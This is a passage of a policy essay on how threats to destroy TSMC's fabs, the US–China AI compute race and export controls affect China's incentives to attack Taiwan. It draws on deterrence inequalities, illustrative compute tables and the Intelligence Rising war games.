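If *N* is half as large as *F*, *r* has to be below one-third. If the leaders care more about people's livelihoods than about denying China the fabs, *N* is negative and they would never give the order.

A sensible government would therefore wait until defeat looked likely. Waiting does not weaken the deterrent in principle, since China gains *K* only if it wins, but the government might wait too long. The fabs on the west coast might fall early, communications might be down, and the people who carried out the order would have to live under Chinese rule afterward.

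Defeated countries sometimes destroy their own assets. In November 1942 French crews sank their fleet at Toulon as German troops arrived. Earlier that year the Dutch blew up much of the oil industry in the East Indies, now Indonesia, ahead of the Japanese army. Japan had expected this and invaded anyway, sending paratroopers to seize the refineries at Palembang before the Dutch could destroy them. At Balikpapan, Japanese soldiers massacred Dutch captives in revenge. By 1943 the fields were producing roughly three-quarters as much oil as before the war. TSMC's fabs would be much harder to restore than oil wells, but the Dutch threat was credible and still did not deter an invader that had come largely for the oil.

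Patrick Mendis and Hon-Min Yau, who teaches at Taiwan's National Defense University, raise a more basic objection in their 2022 National Interest article, *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* Deterrence normally threatens the enemy's assets, they write, but this plan would threaten Taiwan's own. They add that without TSMC, Taiwan would lack chips for its missiles. That would matter only in a long war, because Taiwan would first fight with the missiles it already had. They also point out that firing missiles at SMIC's civilian plants would be hard to justify under the laws of war and would lose Taiwan sympathy abroad when it needed help most.

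### Would the United States bomb a partner's factories?

The United States would have no reason to bomb Taiwan's main industry while American forces were fighting to save the island. After a Chinese victory, bombing the fabs would mean attacking territory held by a nuclear power, and the order would have to come from a president who had just lost the war or decided not to fight it. The threat to destroy the fabs is believable mainly in the short period when American forces are still fighting but have given up hope of holding Taiwan. Even then, a president could get much the same result more safely by refusing to supply the fabs.

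Hioe (2025), writing in the Taiwanese online magazine New Bloom, points out that an American attack on friendly Taiwan would be an act of war. O'Brien's example shows that governments are capable of this. At Mers-el-Kébir in July 1940, the British navy killed nearly 1,300 French sailors, whose country had been Britain's ally until a few weeks before. But Britain feared that the French ships might help Germany invade. The United States would face a serious technological setback, but not the same threat to its survival.

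The United States could strike the fabs with missiles without threatening to do so first. Chinese planners presumably already account for this, as well as for accidents, stray bombs and sabotage by staff. An announced threat would add to deterrence only to the extent that it raised Beijing's estimate of the risk to the fabs.

### An automatic trigger

With an automatic mechanism, no leader would need the nerve to order the fabs destroyed, but Taiwan also couldn't wait to see how the war went. McKinney and Harris suggest a trigger at the start of an invasion, which would destroy the fabs even in wars that Taiwan went on to win. If the CSIS war game is a fair guide, Taiwan would win most wars in which the United States joined the fighting.

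A false alarm could be disastrous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was wrong. Signals around Taiwan are harder to interpret, because China regularly surrounds the island with ships and aircraft for exercises that could turn into an attack. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, has estimated that losing TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. If the chance of a false trigger were 1 percent a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the expected cost would be $20 billion a year. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to cost $10.6 trillion, so the mechanism would offset its own expected cost if it lowered the annual risk of war by about 0.2 percentage points. That would be a modest reduction if the risk were 5 percent a year, but a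 fifth of the total if it were 1 percent.

Requiring a person to confirm the invasion would make accidents less likely, but then Beijing could again hope that the person would hesitate. China could also avoid the trigger through a quarantine or the forced purchase of TSMC that Collins and Erickson imagine, since neither is an invasion.

### Sacks, Flournoy and Chan

David Sacks argues that Washington could stop the fabs by withholding tools and service. If so, there is no need to destroy them. McKinney replies that Chinese engineers would eventually get the fabs running anyway, but that justifies only measures with lasting effects, such as destroying the machines or evacuating the fabs' own engineers. A threat to stop production for a year or two would add almost nothing to an embargo.

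Sacks also doubts that the prospect of ruined fabs would restrain Beijing, given its political reasons for wanting the island. McKinney replies that Beijing still takes chips into account. But he has to show that they matter enough to justify the risks of threatening to destroy the fabs, and he concedes that the threat's effect is "on the margin" and hard to measure.

In the same Milken discussion as Moulton, Flournoy answered the idea with "No, no, no" and her $2 trillion estimate. McKinney finds this strange, because a Chinese invasion would do enormous economic damage in any case. He thinks her objection implies that the United States would keep buying chips from Taiwan under Chinese occupation. His argument is stronger if China wins, since an embargo would keep most of those chips off the market anyway. But if Taiwan holds out, destroying the fabs would turn a disruption of months into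 one of years, which favors Flournoy's position. Collins and Erickson have objected that destruction would lock in the worst outcome. McKinney answers that this is "exactly the point" of a deterrent, but his answer assumes that the deterrent works.

Eric Chan of the US Air Force, replying to McKinney and Harris's article, argued that losing the Taiwanese and Chinese chip industries would do China little harm compared with the war itself, and that a guerrilla campaign would not frighten a government with decades of experience in crushing resistance. He doubted that waiting was becoming worse for Beijing, since polls show that most people in Taiwan want to keep the status quo. He also noted that the United States was already offering the reassurances that McKinney and Harris recommended. Roger Cliff (2022) explains and assesses Chan's reply in *Broken Nest*, an Army War College podcast.

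Cliff mostly agrees about the costs. China exported more than $600 billion a year to the United States and Japan alone, and a war would probably end that trade. Both men may understate the importance of chips, which account for most of China's estimated loss in a blockade. But a war would stop the supply of chips even if the fabs survived, so destroying them would add to *L* only after the fighting ends, by delaying the recovery.

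Chan's alternative was to threaten to destroy the invasion force and wear down the rest of China's military. Cliff thinks this could bring on the all-out war everyone wants to avoid, and prefers to concentrate on stopping a landing. He still sees some merit in the Broken Nest plan, because anything that makes an attack more damaging to China "can only contribute" to deterring one. But the threat could have other effects. Yadav and Reason point out that Taiwan might take American advice to destroy the fabs as a sign that little help was coming, and that the United States would have less reason to launch a counteroffensive with the industry gone.

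### Taiwan's rejections and the "blow up TSMC" rumor

Taiwan's government has rejected the idea at least twice. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, head of the National Security Bureau, said there was no need to destroy TSMC because it could not operate without foreign equipment. Even if China got hold of "the golden hen", he said, it would not lay golden eggs (Sims). In May 2023, after Moulton's remarks, Defense Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, Taiwan News reported. Chiu was refusing to let a foreign government destroy the factories. Neither man ruled out a secret Taiwanese plan, but the government can't use the threat as a deterrent while denying it would ever carry it out.

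Pro-Beijing accounts have spread a cruder version, in which Washington plans to blow up TSMC. According to McKinney, they nearly always left out that the proposal was a response to a Chinese invasion. He cites Taiwanese researchers who studied foreign influence on the island's 2022 elections, and the writer Neal Robbins, who compared the campaign to those run by secret propaganda units of the Chinese army. The resemblance doesn't prove who was behind the campaign, and McKinney is defending his own article. But part of the campaign was open, since Sacks notes that Chinese state media began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" in February 2023, and that Foreign Minister Qin Gang repeated the phrase the following month.

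The rumor mixed a false claim about American policy with real statements by prominent Americans. McKinney takes the Taiwanese denunciations as a sign that the campaign worked, but Chiu was answering a question about what a congressman had actually said. Hioe writes in *Bad Taiwan Takes* that Colby endorsed the idea by sharing a clip of Moulton posted by Carl Zha, a pro-Beijing influencer. The original article left the decision to Taiwan. Colby's reply that it was "not just a Taiwanese decision" was much closer to what Chinese propagandists were alleging.

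Sacks fears that talk of destroying the fabs persuades people in Taiwan that the United States sees them as a pawn, and makes them less willing to resist. Yadav and Reason expect that if Taiwan destroyed the fabs, Beijing would claim it had wanted to save an industry that "separatists" chose to ruin. None of these writers measures the effect on public opinion, but Hioe reports alarm and anger in Taiwan over Colby's comments. McKinney and Harris's plan requires Taiwanese people to be ready to resist for years, so a proposal that leaves them feeling abandoned undermines the rest of the plan.

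### How much the threat adds when *K* is small

A threat to destroy the fabs works mainly by lowering *K*, the value of the captured fabs. If *s* is the chance, as Beijing sees it, that the fabs would be lost for good, an attack pays only if

**p > (W + L + C − D) / (V + (1 − s) × K)**

Suppose that *K* is worth 5 percent of *V*, the political value of unification, and that China would attack if it saw at least a 60 percent chance of success. If China were certain that the fabs would be destroyed, it would need a 63 percent chance of success, and if it thought their destruction as likely as not, about 61.5 percent. The threat would be powerful only if *K* were large. For example, if *K* were half of *V*, certain destruction would raise the required chance of success from 60 to 90 percent. Most analysts think *K* is small, and the risk of wartime damage reduces it further.

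Side effects could easily cancel a gain of three points. In the earlier example, American intervention cut China's chance of success from 80 to 40 percent. If Beijing concluded that the United States was 7.5 percentage points less likely to defend Taiwan because the fabs would be destroyed or disabled, it would rate its chance of success three points higher. A loss of morale in Taiwan could have the same effect. And if China attacked to cut off America's chip supply, the loss of the fabs would help it achieve that aim.

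A remote off switch that Taiwan, ASML and the Dutch government quietly control, along with visas for engineers, would lower *K* somewhat without most of these side effects. Adding public American threats to bomb TSMC would lower *K* only slightly more, and people in Taiwan would conclude that Washington was already planning for their defeat.

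## Whether the AI race gives China a reason to cut off Taiwan's chips

China might attack Taiwan to stop the United States from getting Taiwan's chips, even if the fabs never worked again. This gain is *D* in the inequality, and China could get it without winning the war. When most advanced chips went into phones and laptops, *D* was hard to take seriously, because depriving Americans of new devices would be a poor reason to start a war. *D* deserves more attention if access to the chips determines which country leads in AI, and if that lead has large consequences beyond AI.

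### The argument and its premises

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, make the fullest case that the AI race could push China to attack. Aidan Powers-Riggs works at CSIS and Sam Bresnick at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could give one country a decisive economic and military advantage over the other.
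2. The American lead in AI is narrow and depends largely on having better chips, and more of them.
3. Virtually all of these chips come from Taiwan.
4. Chinese leaders may come to believe that they are falling irrevocably behind.

If all this is true, an attack could both achieve unification and level the AI race. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe this as a danger to watch for, but expect politics to remain the main factor in Beijing's decisions about Taiwan. They also point out that China's economy is fragile and that corruption scandals have raised doubts about its army. Xi may even think that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, is hype.

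TSMC makes nearly all leading AI accelerators, mostly in Taiwan. Nobody knows yet whether AI will be decisive, but Chinese leaders would act on what they believe, and prominent Americans keep telling them it will be. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that the administration would "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities" that threaten Americans.

The American lead in AI depends less on chips than the argument requires. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite a huge gap in compute. Hsiao's article for the Council on Foreign Relations describes how Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, rattled Washington and Wall Street. Lack of compute did force DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, to delay a model, and its chief executive has called access to advanced chips the company's biggest challenge. RAND's *China's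 AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) locates the American advantage in the total compute the country can use to run AI across its economy. On that view, a cut-off would reduce the number of people and companies that could use American models more than it would reduce the models' quality.

A lead of a few months also gives little reason to fear falling irrevocably behind. The fear makes more sense if AI systems start to do much of the work of building their successors, because a small lead could then grow quickly. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes it as central to the American debate over technology controls. It is much harder to tell how seriously China's leaders take it.

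Governments have considered attacking a rival to prevent a technological breakthrough before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could do little to retaliate. An attack on Taiwan to hold back American AI would be much closer to the 1960s case than to the Israeli one.

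### Would China overtake the United States?

The boldest claim about *D* comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They write that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI far more than Chinese AI. They add that an invasion could reverse the West's advantage in chips, and that China might then gain a decisive advantage in AI and "potentially become a unipolar force". As evidence, they note that China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the United States committed in the $52 billion CHIPS Act of 2022.

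The West could lose far more than China and still stay ahead. In an example with invented numbers, the American side holds 10 units of compute and plans to add 10 in the first year and 20 in the second. China holds 2 units and plans to add 2 and then 3. After two years the totals would be 40 and 7, a ratio of 5.7 to 1.

Now suppose that China cuts off Taiwan's chips at the start. Let *u* be the share of its planned new chips that the American side still gets, and *c* the same share for China. After two years the ratio is

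**(10 + 30*u*) / (2 + 5*c*)**

If the American side gets 15 percent of its planned chips and China gets 75 percent, the American side ends up with 14.5 units and China with 5.75, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. The American side loses 25.5 units, almost two-thirds of what it would have had, while China loses 1.25, less than a fifth. Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that the West would suffer more, but in this example it still leads, though by less than half the original ratio.

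| Case | *u* | *c* | US side | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 100% | 100% | 40 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Basic cut-off | 15% | 75% | 14.5 | 5.75 | 2.5 |
| The US side gets no new chips at all | 0% | 75% | 10 | 5.75 | 1.7 |
| Arizona and Samsung supply more | 30% | 75% | 19 | 5.75 | 3.3 |
| China loses its TSMC-made chips too | 15% | 40% | 14.5 | 4 | 3.6 |
| War also stops most Chinese fabs | 15% | 10% | 14.5 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
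| Both sides' compute was on course to grow 3.3-fold a year | 15% | 75% | 24.8 | 16.8 | 1.5 |

Even with no new chips, the American side would still be ahead after two years because it started with so many. If China's planned additions grew to 5 units in the third year and 8 in the fourth, and it kept 75 percent of them, it would have 9.5 units after three years and 15.5 after four. It would pass the American side's 10 units in the fourth year if the United States and its allies had built nothing in the meantime.

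### How much compute each side has

The usual unit of AI compute is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

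Counting chips by owner instead of location gives a wider gap. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American technology companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. This count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies that the world had roughly 20 million. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share to between 8 and 9 percent, close to the 10 percent in the count by location.

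The gap in new production is even wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, or 26 times as many. If Nvidia's output fell to 15 percent of its forecast and Huawei's only to 75 percent, Nvidia would still produce about 3.5 million a year and Huawei 660,000. At that level, Huawei would match Nvidia only if Nvidia's output fell below 3 percent of its forecast, so by this measure the invented example overstates how well China would do.

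In another respect, the example favors the United States. It has American compute doubling every year, but the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The faster compute grows, the sooner new chips outweigh old ones, and the less a large existing stock protects its owner. If both sides in the example were on course for 3.3-fold growth, the basic cut-off would leave the United States ahead of China by a factor of only 1.5, as the last row of the table shows. Growth has slowed a little since the surge of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is still faster than the doubling in the example.

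The American industry has little spare supply, either. The think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become a limit on how fast companies could add compute. A company already waiting for chips would feel a cut-off almost immediately.

### China's use of TSMC's chips

China's own AI industry also depends on chips from Taiwan. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC processor dies and South Korean memory in Huawei's Ascend 910C, both of which Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled. Huawei will probably make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about 430,000 of them with memory left from the old stockpile or smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

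Nvidia's chips matter even more to China than the foreign parts Huawei uses. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be roughly a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling.

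A cut-off would end most of this supply. Smugglers can't divert chips that TSMC has not made, and the United States could use law or diplomacy to restrict China's access to rented chips abroad. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay posted on a forum for AI forecasters, says that Washington would almost certainly stop all legal sales to China and crack down on smuggling once a war began. Its author therefore thinks, with little confidence, that the United States might keep much of its advantage. If China kept 40 percent of its planned additions instead of 75, the ratio in the example would be 3.6 to 1, or 2.5 to 1 under the faster growth rate.

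China is trying to reduce this dependence, which would make a cut-off more attractive. Hsiao treats the proposed rule against Chinese companies using foreign foundries as evidence that Xi doesn't want Taiwan for its fabs. That may be right about the capture motive, but the rule would also raise *D*, because China would have less to lose from a TSMC shutdown once its AI companies had stopped using TSMC.

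### Factories abroad and damage to China

The American side's 15 percent could come from TSMC's Arizona fab, Samsung and Intel. The Arizona fab makes chips for Nvidia, but most of them need packaging in Taiwan, so some finished wafers might sit in storage until companies expanded packaging elsewhere. South Korea has much of the world's remaining advanced capacity. Samsung could make some AI chips, but designers would need a year or more to adapt most of their products to its process, and South Korean ports would be close to the fighting. Intel has fabs in the United States and packaging of its own.

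The American share would probably start well below 15 percent and rise. If the American side received 5 percent of the planned chips in the first year and 30 percent in the second, it would have 16.5 units after two years, slightly more than in the basic case. The forum essay cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that the world's output of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. These estimates are so far apart that Chinese leaders could not know how long the benefit of a cut-off would last.

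War could also hurt Chinese chipmaking badly. According to the forum essay, Chinese fabs would suffer less than Taiwan's because they would be difficult to stop without bombing, but this may underestimate the effect of an embargo. Chinese fabs still depend on imported photoresist, and SMIC's best machines apparently depend on foreign servicing. If Japan and the Netherlands joined an embargo, many of SMIC's lines might run out of supplies before the war ended.

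In the basic case, China gains nothing from the cut-off if it keeps less than about 11 percent of its own planned additions, because the ratio is then no better for China than it would have been in peacetime. A cut-off that left both industries nearly idle would gain China very little, because the ratio would stay close to its starting value of 5 to 1.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Installed chips would be worth more if AI systems could do AI research. A country could then run thousands of automated researchers on the chips it already had, and the better algorithms they discovered would make each chip more useful, partly making up for missing hardware. The United States would begin the war with at least five times as many chips as China, so it could run far more of these researchers.

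It could also move chips to more urgent work. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably did not go to the leading AI companies. Suppose 3 of the American side's 10 units in the example were doing AI research and the rest were serving customers or doing other work. Moving 3 more to research would double its compute without any new chips. Businesses would object in normal times, but in a deep recession many of them would use less AI anyway.

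New chips would still matter. AI research has needed more compute every year, and a fixed stock of chips might slow progress even if AI systems did most of the research. Chinese researchers could also steal or copy American discoveries, and then the number of chips each country had to run the new models would matter more than which country made the discoveries first.

A cut-off would help China most if a decisive AI breakthrough needed chips that TSMC had not yet made and came before anyone could replace TSMC. If the breakthrough were only a few months away, the Americans would probably already have the chips they needed, and a war would give them a reason to hurry. If it were ten years away, they would have time to build fabs elsewhere. A breakthrough two to four years away might meet both conditions, but AI experts disagree by much more than that about when it will come, so Xi would have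 to start a war on the basis of one disputed forecast.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect a cut-off to benefit China less as American fabs open, which could tempt China to act early. But China might act too early or too late, a reason for caution that they don't discuss.

### The Intelligence Rising games

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI, provides some evidence of what people do when they play China in an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's moves on Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and took over TSMC's fabs.

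Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research among the available projects. All the teams commit before they learn what the others have chosen, and they can also act in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players.

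Seizing the fabs set American companies back significantly, and in some games China gained compute by restarting production. In other games China blockaded the island or disrupted its chip exports. These moves tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and made the world less stable. The facilitators concluded that Taiwan often mattered but did not usually decide the game. They also saw that in "quite a few games" the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI, which fits the argument for a cut-off.

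The result about Taiwan can't be read as a one-in-three chance that China will invade for chips, because in most games the players were not Chinese officials or even specialists on China. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The organizers recruited groups by word of mouth and held the in-person games in Europe, the United States and Singapore. People who already think AI is the most important issue in the world will probably think of Taiwan as a source of chips before they think of it as a dispute left over from China's civil war.

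The rules also push players that way. The designers wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and a team can win by developing the most advanced AI. A player who captures TSMC does not have to live through the recession that follows or fear for the Communist Party's hold on power. Whether China's team can restart a captured fab depends on the facilitator's judgment and dice rolls. In reality, restarting one might take China many years.

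The evidence is thin in other ways. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors don't say how many games count as "most recent". They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games on the standard form, and for many of the others they relied on memory or on reports to clients. The three facilitators had also designed the game, and acknowledge that they may have steered its stories.

Because the Chinese teams seized the fabs, the games also don't show whether they wanted to own TSMC or to deny its chips to the United States. Still, the games make it more plausible that intelligent people who believe in a decisive AI race, and find themselves losing it, would think of attacking Taiwan.

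### Why a threat to destroy the fabs can't prevent a cut-off

If Taiwan destroyed TSMC's fabs, as some have proposed, it would punish an attacker that wanted to use them but achieve the aim of one that wanted to keep their chips from American companies. The cut-off would also last longer, because a blockade can end in a day and rebuilding the fabs would take years.

In the earlier Broken Nest example, the captured fabs were worth 5 percent of *V*, the political value of unification, and the certainty that they would be destroyed raised the chance of success China needed from 60 to 63 percent. Suppose that destroying the fabs also raised *D* by 3 percent of *V*, because the American side would go without Taiwan's chips for longer. The required chance of success would fall back to 60 percent, and the threat would have no deterrent effect. If *D* rose by more than that, the threat would make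 an attack slightly more attractive. China would also go without Taiwan's chips for longer, which would make an attack less attractive, but this would matter less as China became more self-sufficient.

A reversible shutdown, like the remote switch ASML and TSMC reportedly have, avoids part of the problem because Taiwan's engineers could restart the machines if Taiwan survived. An attacker that wanted only to cut off chips therefore could not count on years of delay.

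To deter China from cutting off Taiwan's chips for this reason, a threat would have to reduce what China gained by doing so. McKinney and Harris's less famous proposal, to fire missiles at SMIC and other Chinese plants, would do that better than their plan for TSMC. In the basic case above, retaliation that held China to 11 percent of its planned additions would cancel the gain. But missile strikes would mean attacking the mainland of a nuclear power, and the forum essay leaves open whether the United States could do so without starting a nuclear war. An embargo on chemicals and spare parts would be slower but much safer, as would moving production and packaging out of Taiwan, which would reduce *D* without threatening anyone.

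### Cheaper ways to catch up

A war would be a very expensive way for China to improve its position in AI. It could cost the country 11 percent of its GDP in the first year, or roughly $2 trillion, about forty times the $52 billion in the CHIPS Act. That much money could pay for many engineers, power plants and less efficient chips, though not for the EUV machines that ASML isn't allowed to sell to China.

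Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* suggests that China's leaders might accept even a global depression if they came out of it far stronger. It covers a September 2025 congressional hearing where Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, warned that China might be the country to put AGI to work in its factories. His scenario is possible, but the article offers no evidence that anyone in Beijing has made such a calculation. Epoch AI estimates that China's whole economy, not only AI, is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as that of the United States, so the shock that produces *D* would also produce a large *L*.

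China has already found easier ways to get computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, Grunewald writes. Legal imports could supply even more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. Beijing needs only an American president willing to allow the sales, and Washington has already approved some.

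These routes have become less reliable. Nanos and his co-authors describe new American restrictions in late 2026, with more legislation on the way, and write that the "status quo is not coming back". If Washington closed every peaceful way for China to obtain advanced chips, an attack would look less bad to Beijing. Even so, Beijing would probably try harder to smuggle chips or bargain for them before going to war.

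China could also pressure the United States without acting against Taiwan. It has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). It has already restricted rare earth exports in response to American technology controls. Such pressure may weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, but Beijing can apply it gradually and stop when it gets a concession.

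China has another option. Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly argue that a government that fears a rival's AI project can sabotage it, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centers. A cyberattack would take far fewer resources than an invasion. It would also reach the chips already running in the United States, which a cut-off would not affect. Sabotage also carries a serious risk of war, but China could try it without sending an army across the strait.

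China might use a limited attack to gain access to chips rather than cut off everyone's supply. The forum essay describes a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan, or seizes a few outlying islands, to make the United States loosen export controls or share TSMC's technology. An American government that did not care much about AGI might accept. China would lose less this way than by destroying the industry, and would have more compute.

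With so many alternatives, *D* alone is very unlikely to start a war. It could still matter to a government that was already close to attacking for political reasons. Chips raise the chance of success that China needs because losing them would hurt its economy, and they lower it because losing them would hurt the United States. Leaving aside the value of captured fabs and any effect on American intervention, the net change is

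**(*L*<sub>chips</sub> − *D*) / (*V* + *K*)**

where *L*<sub>chips</sub> is China's economic loss from the missing chips. Suppose that this loss is worth 10 percent of *V* and *K* together, and *D* is worth 4 percent. Chips then raise the required chance of success by 6 percentage points, where they would have raised it by 10 without the AI race. The shield is weaker but still a shield. For chips to make an attack more likely through these two effects, China's leaders would have to value the damage to American AI more highly than the damage to their own economy, and expect the American side to need years to recover.

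## How export controls and factories abroad change the incentives over time

Two American policies are changing how much China would lose from a chip shortage of its own (*L*<sub>chips</sub>) and how much it would gain from an American shortage (*D*). Export controls keep many of Taiwan's best chips out of China in peacetime, so China would lose fewer of them in a war. Onshoring, which moves chip production to the customer's own country, makes the United States less dependent on Taiwan. This reduces what China could gain from a cut-off, but it also gives Washington less reason to fight.

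### The controls in late 2026

The United States first applied export controls to individual Chinese companies. In 2018 it barred ZTE, a telecom equipment maker, from buying American parts, and in 2020 it cut Huawei off from TSMC. In October 2022 it extended the controls to all of China, restricting sales of the best AI accelerators and the tools for making advanced chips.

The United States has since alternately loosened and tightened its export rules on accelerators. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, but he excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Chinese companies could also rent time on chips they could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes.

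The Commerce Department moved to close it with an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Officials now treat remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. Cloud companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access, and the research firm SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled AI cloud business (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The department also began requiring licenses for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

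The ban on selling EUV chipmaking machines to China has held. Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting some of the better DUV machines in 2023, but Chinese companies still buy other DUV models.

Taiwan also has its own export controls. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a government permit to ship them anything. TSMC had already stopped making AI chips at 7 nm and below for Chinese customers in November 2024, on American orders. It can still make other advanced chips for them, such as Xiaomi's 2025 phone processor, which uses TSMC's 3 nm process.

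### McKinney's argument against the controls

McKinney thinks supporters of the controls have overlooked how the controls affect deterrence. The more Washington withholds in peacetime, he writes, "the less the technological shock when all access is denied in war." Chinese companies that can't buy from Taiwan have to find substitutes, and each one they find reduces China's dependence on Taiwan. If they fail, he thinks Beijing may conclude that it can only get ahead in computing by seizing Taiwan's chip industry. The controls would thus either lower *L* or raise *K*, the value of captured fabs.

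The danger from a higher *K* is the smaller of the two, since China probably could not get leading-edge chips out of the fabs for years. The fall in *L* is real, but its immediate size depends on how much of China's loss would come from chips that the controls already keep out. If that share is *a*, chips raise the chance of success that China needs by

**(1 − *a*) × *L*<sub>chips</sub> / (*V* + *K*)**

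If the chip loss is worth 10 percent of *V* and *K* together, and a fifth of that loss comes from chips that China already can't get, the protection drops from 10 percentage points to 8. The true share may be less than a fifth, since most of the loss would come from missing chips for phones, cars and machinery, and Chinese companies can still buy those chips.

McKinney's point about substitutes matters more over time, because a Chinese buyer who fears further export controls has reason to avoid all Taiwanese chips. China's share of Taiwan's chip exports fell slowly, from 61.2 percent in 2020 to 53.8 percent in 2023, according to *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, published by the Stockholm think tank ISDP. At that pace, the share would still be near 40 percent in 2029. The decline may also be a poor measure of Chinese demand, since the share falls whenever American companies buy more. ISDP adds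 that China didn't reach its 2020 target for domestic chip production until 2022.

Controls could have a quicker effect through the expectations that Copeland stresses, if Beijing foresees ever-tighter ones.

### Thompson's case for selling China more

In February 2025, Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived in Taipei on and off for two decades, proposed reversing much of the policy in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He wrote that the controls had made China less dependent on Taiwan while the American AI industry became completely dependent on it. He would let Huawei and other Chinese companies make chips at TSMC again and buy Nvidia's best chips. He would also close the loopholes in the controls on chipmaking tools, so that SMIC fell further behind. Chinese companies would still use SMIC, but they would give it fewer orders and would no longer be desperate for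 it to succeed.

Thompson also thinks the controls would be risky if they worked too well. In his view, China has been able to wait because its military and industrial position improves every year. If the United States were about to develop AI that mattered on the battlefield, and China could not do the same, Beijing would have reason to move against Taiwan sooner, especially while that AI ran on chips made there.

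Thompson admits that some of his ideas are "downright dangerous", and his plan also depends on Beijing's cooperation. After what happened to ZTE and Huawei, Chinese leaders know that Washington can withdraw access at any time, and they are considering banning Chinese companies from using foreign foundries. Cheap, excellent chips from TSMC might tempt the companies, but the government could still make them buy from SMIC. A stricter ban on tools would also push China to develop its own, a risk that Thompson accepts.

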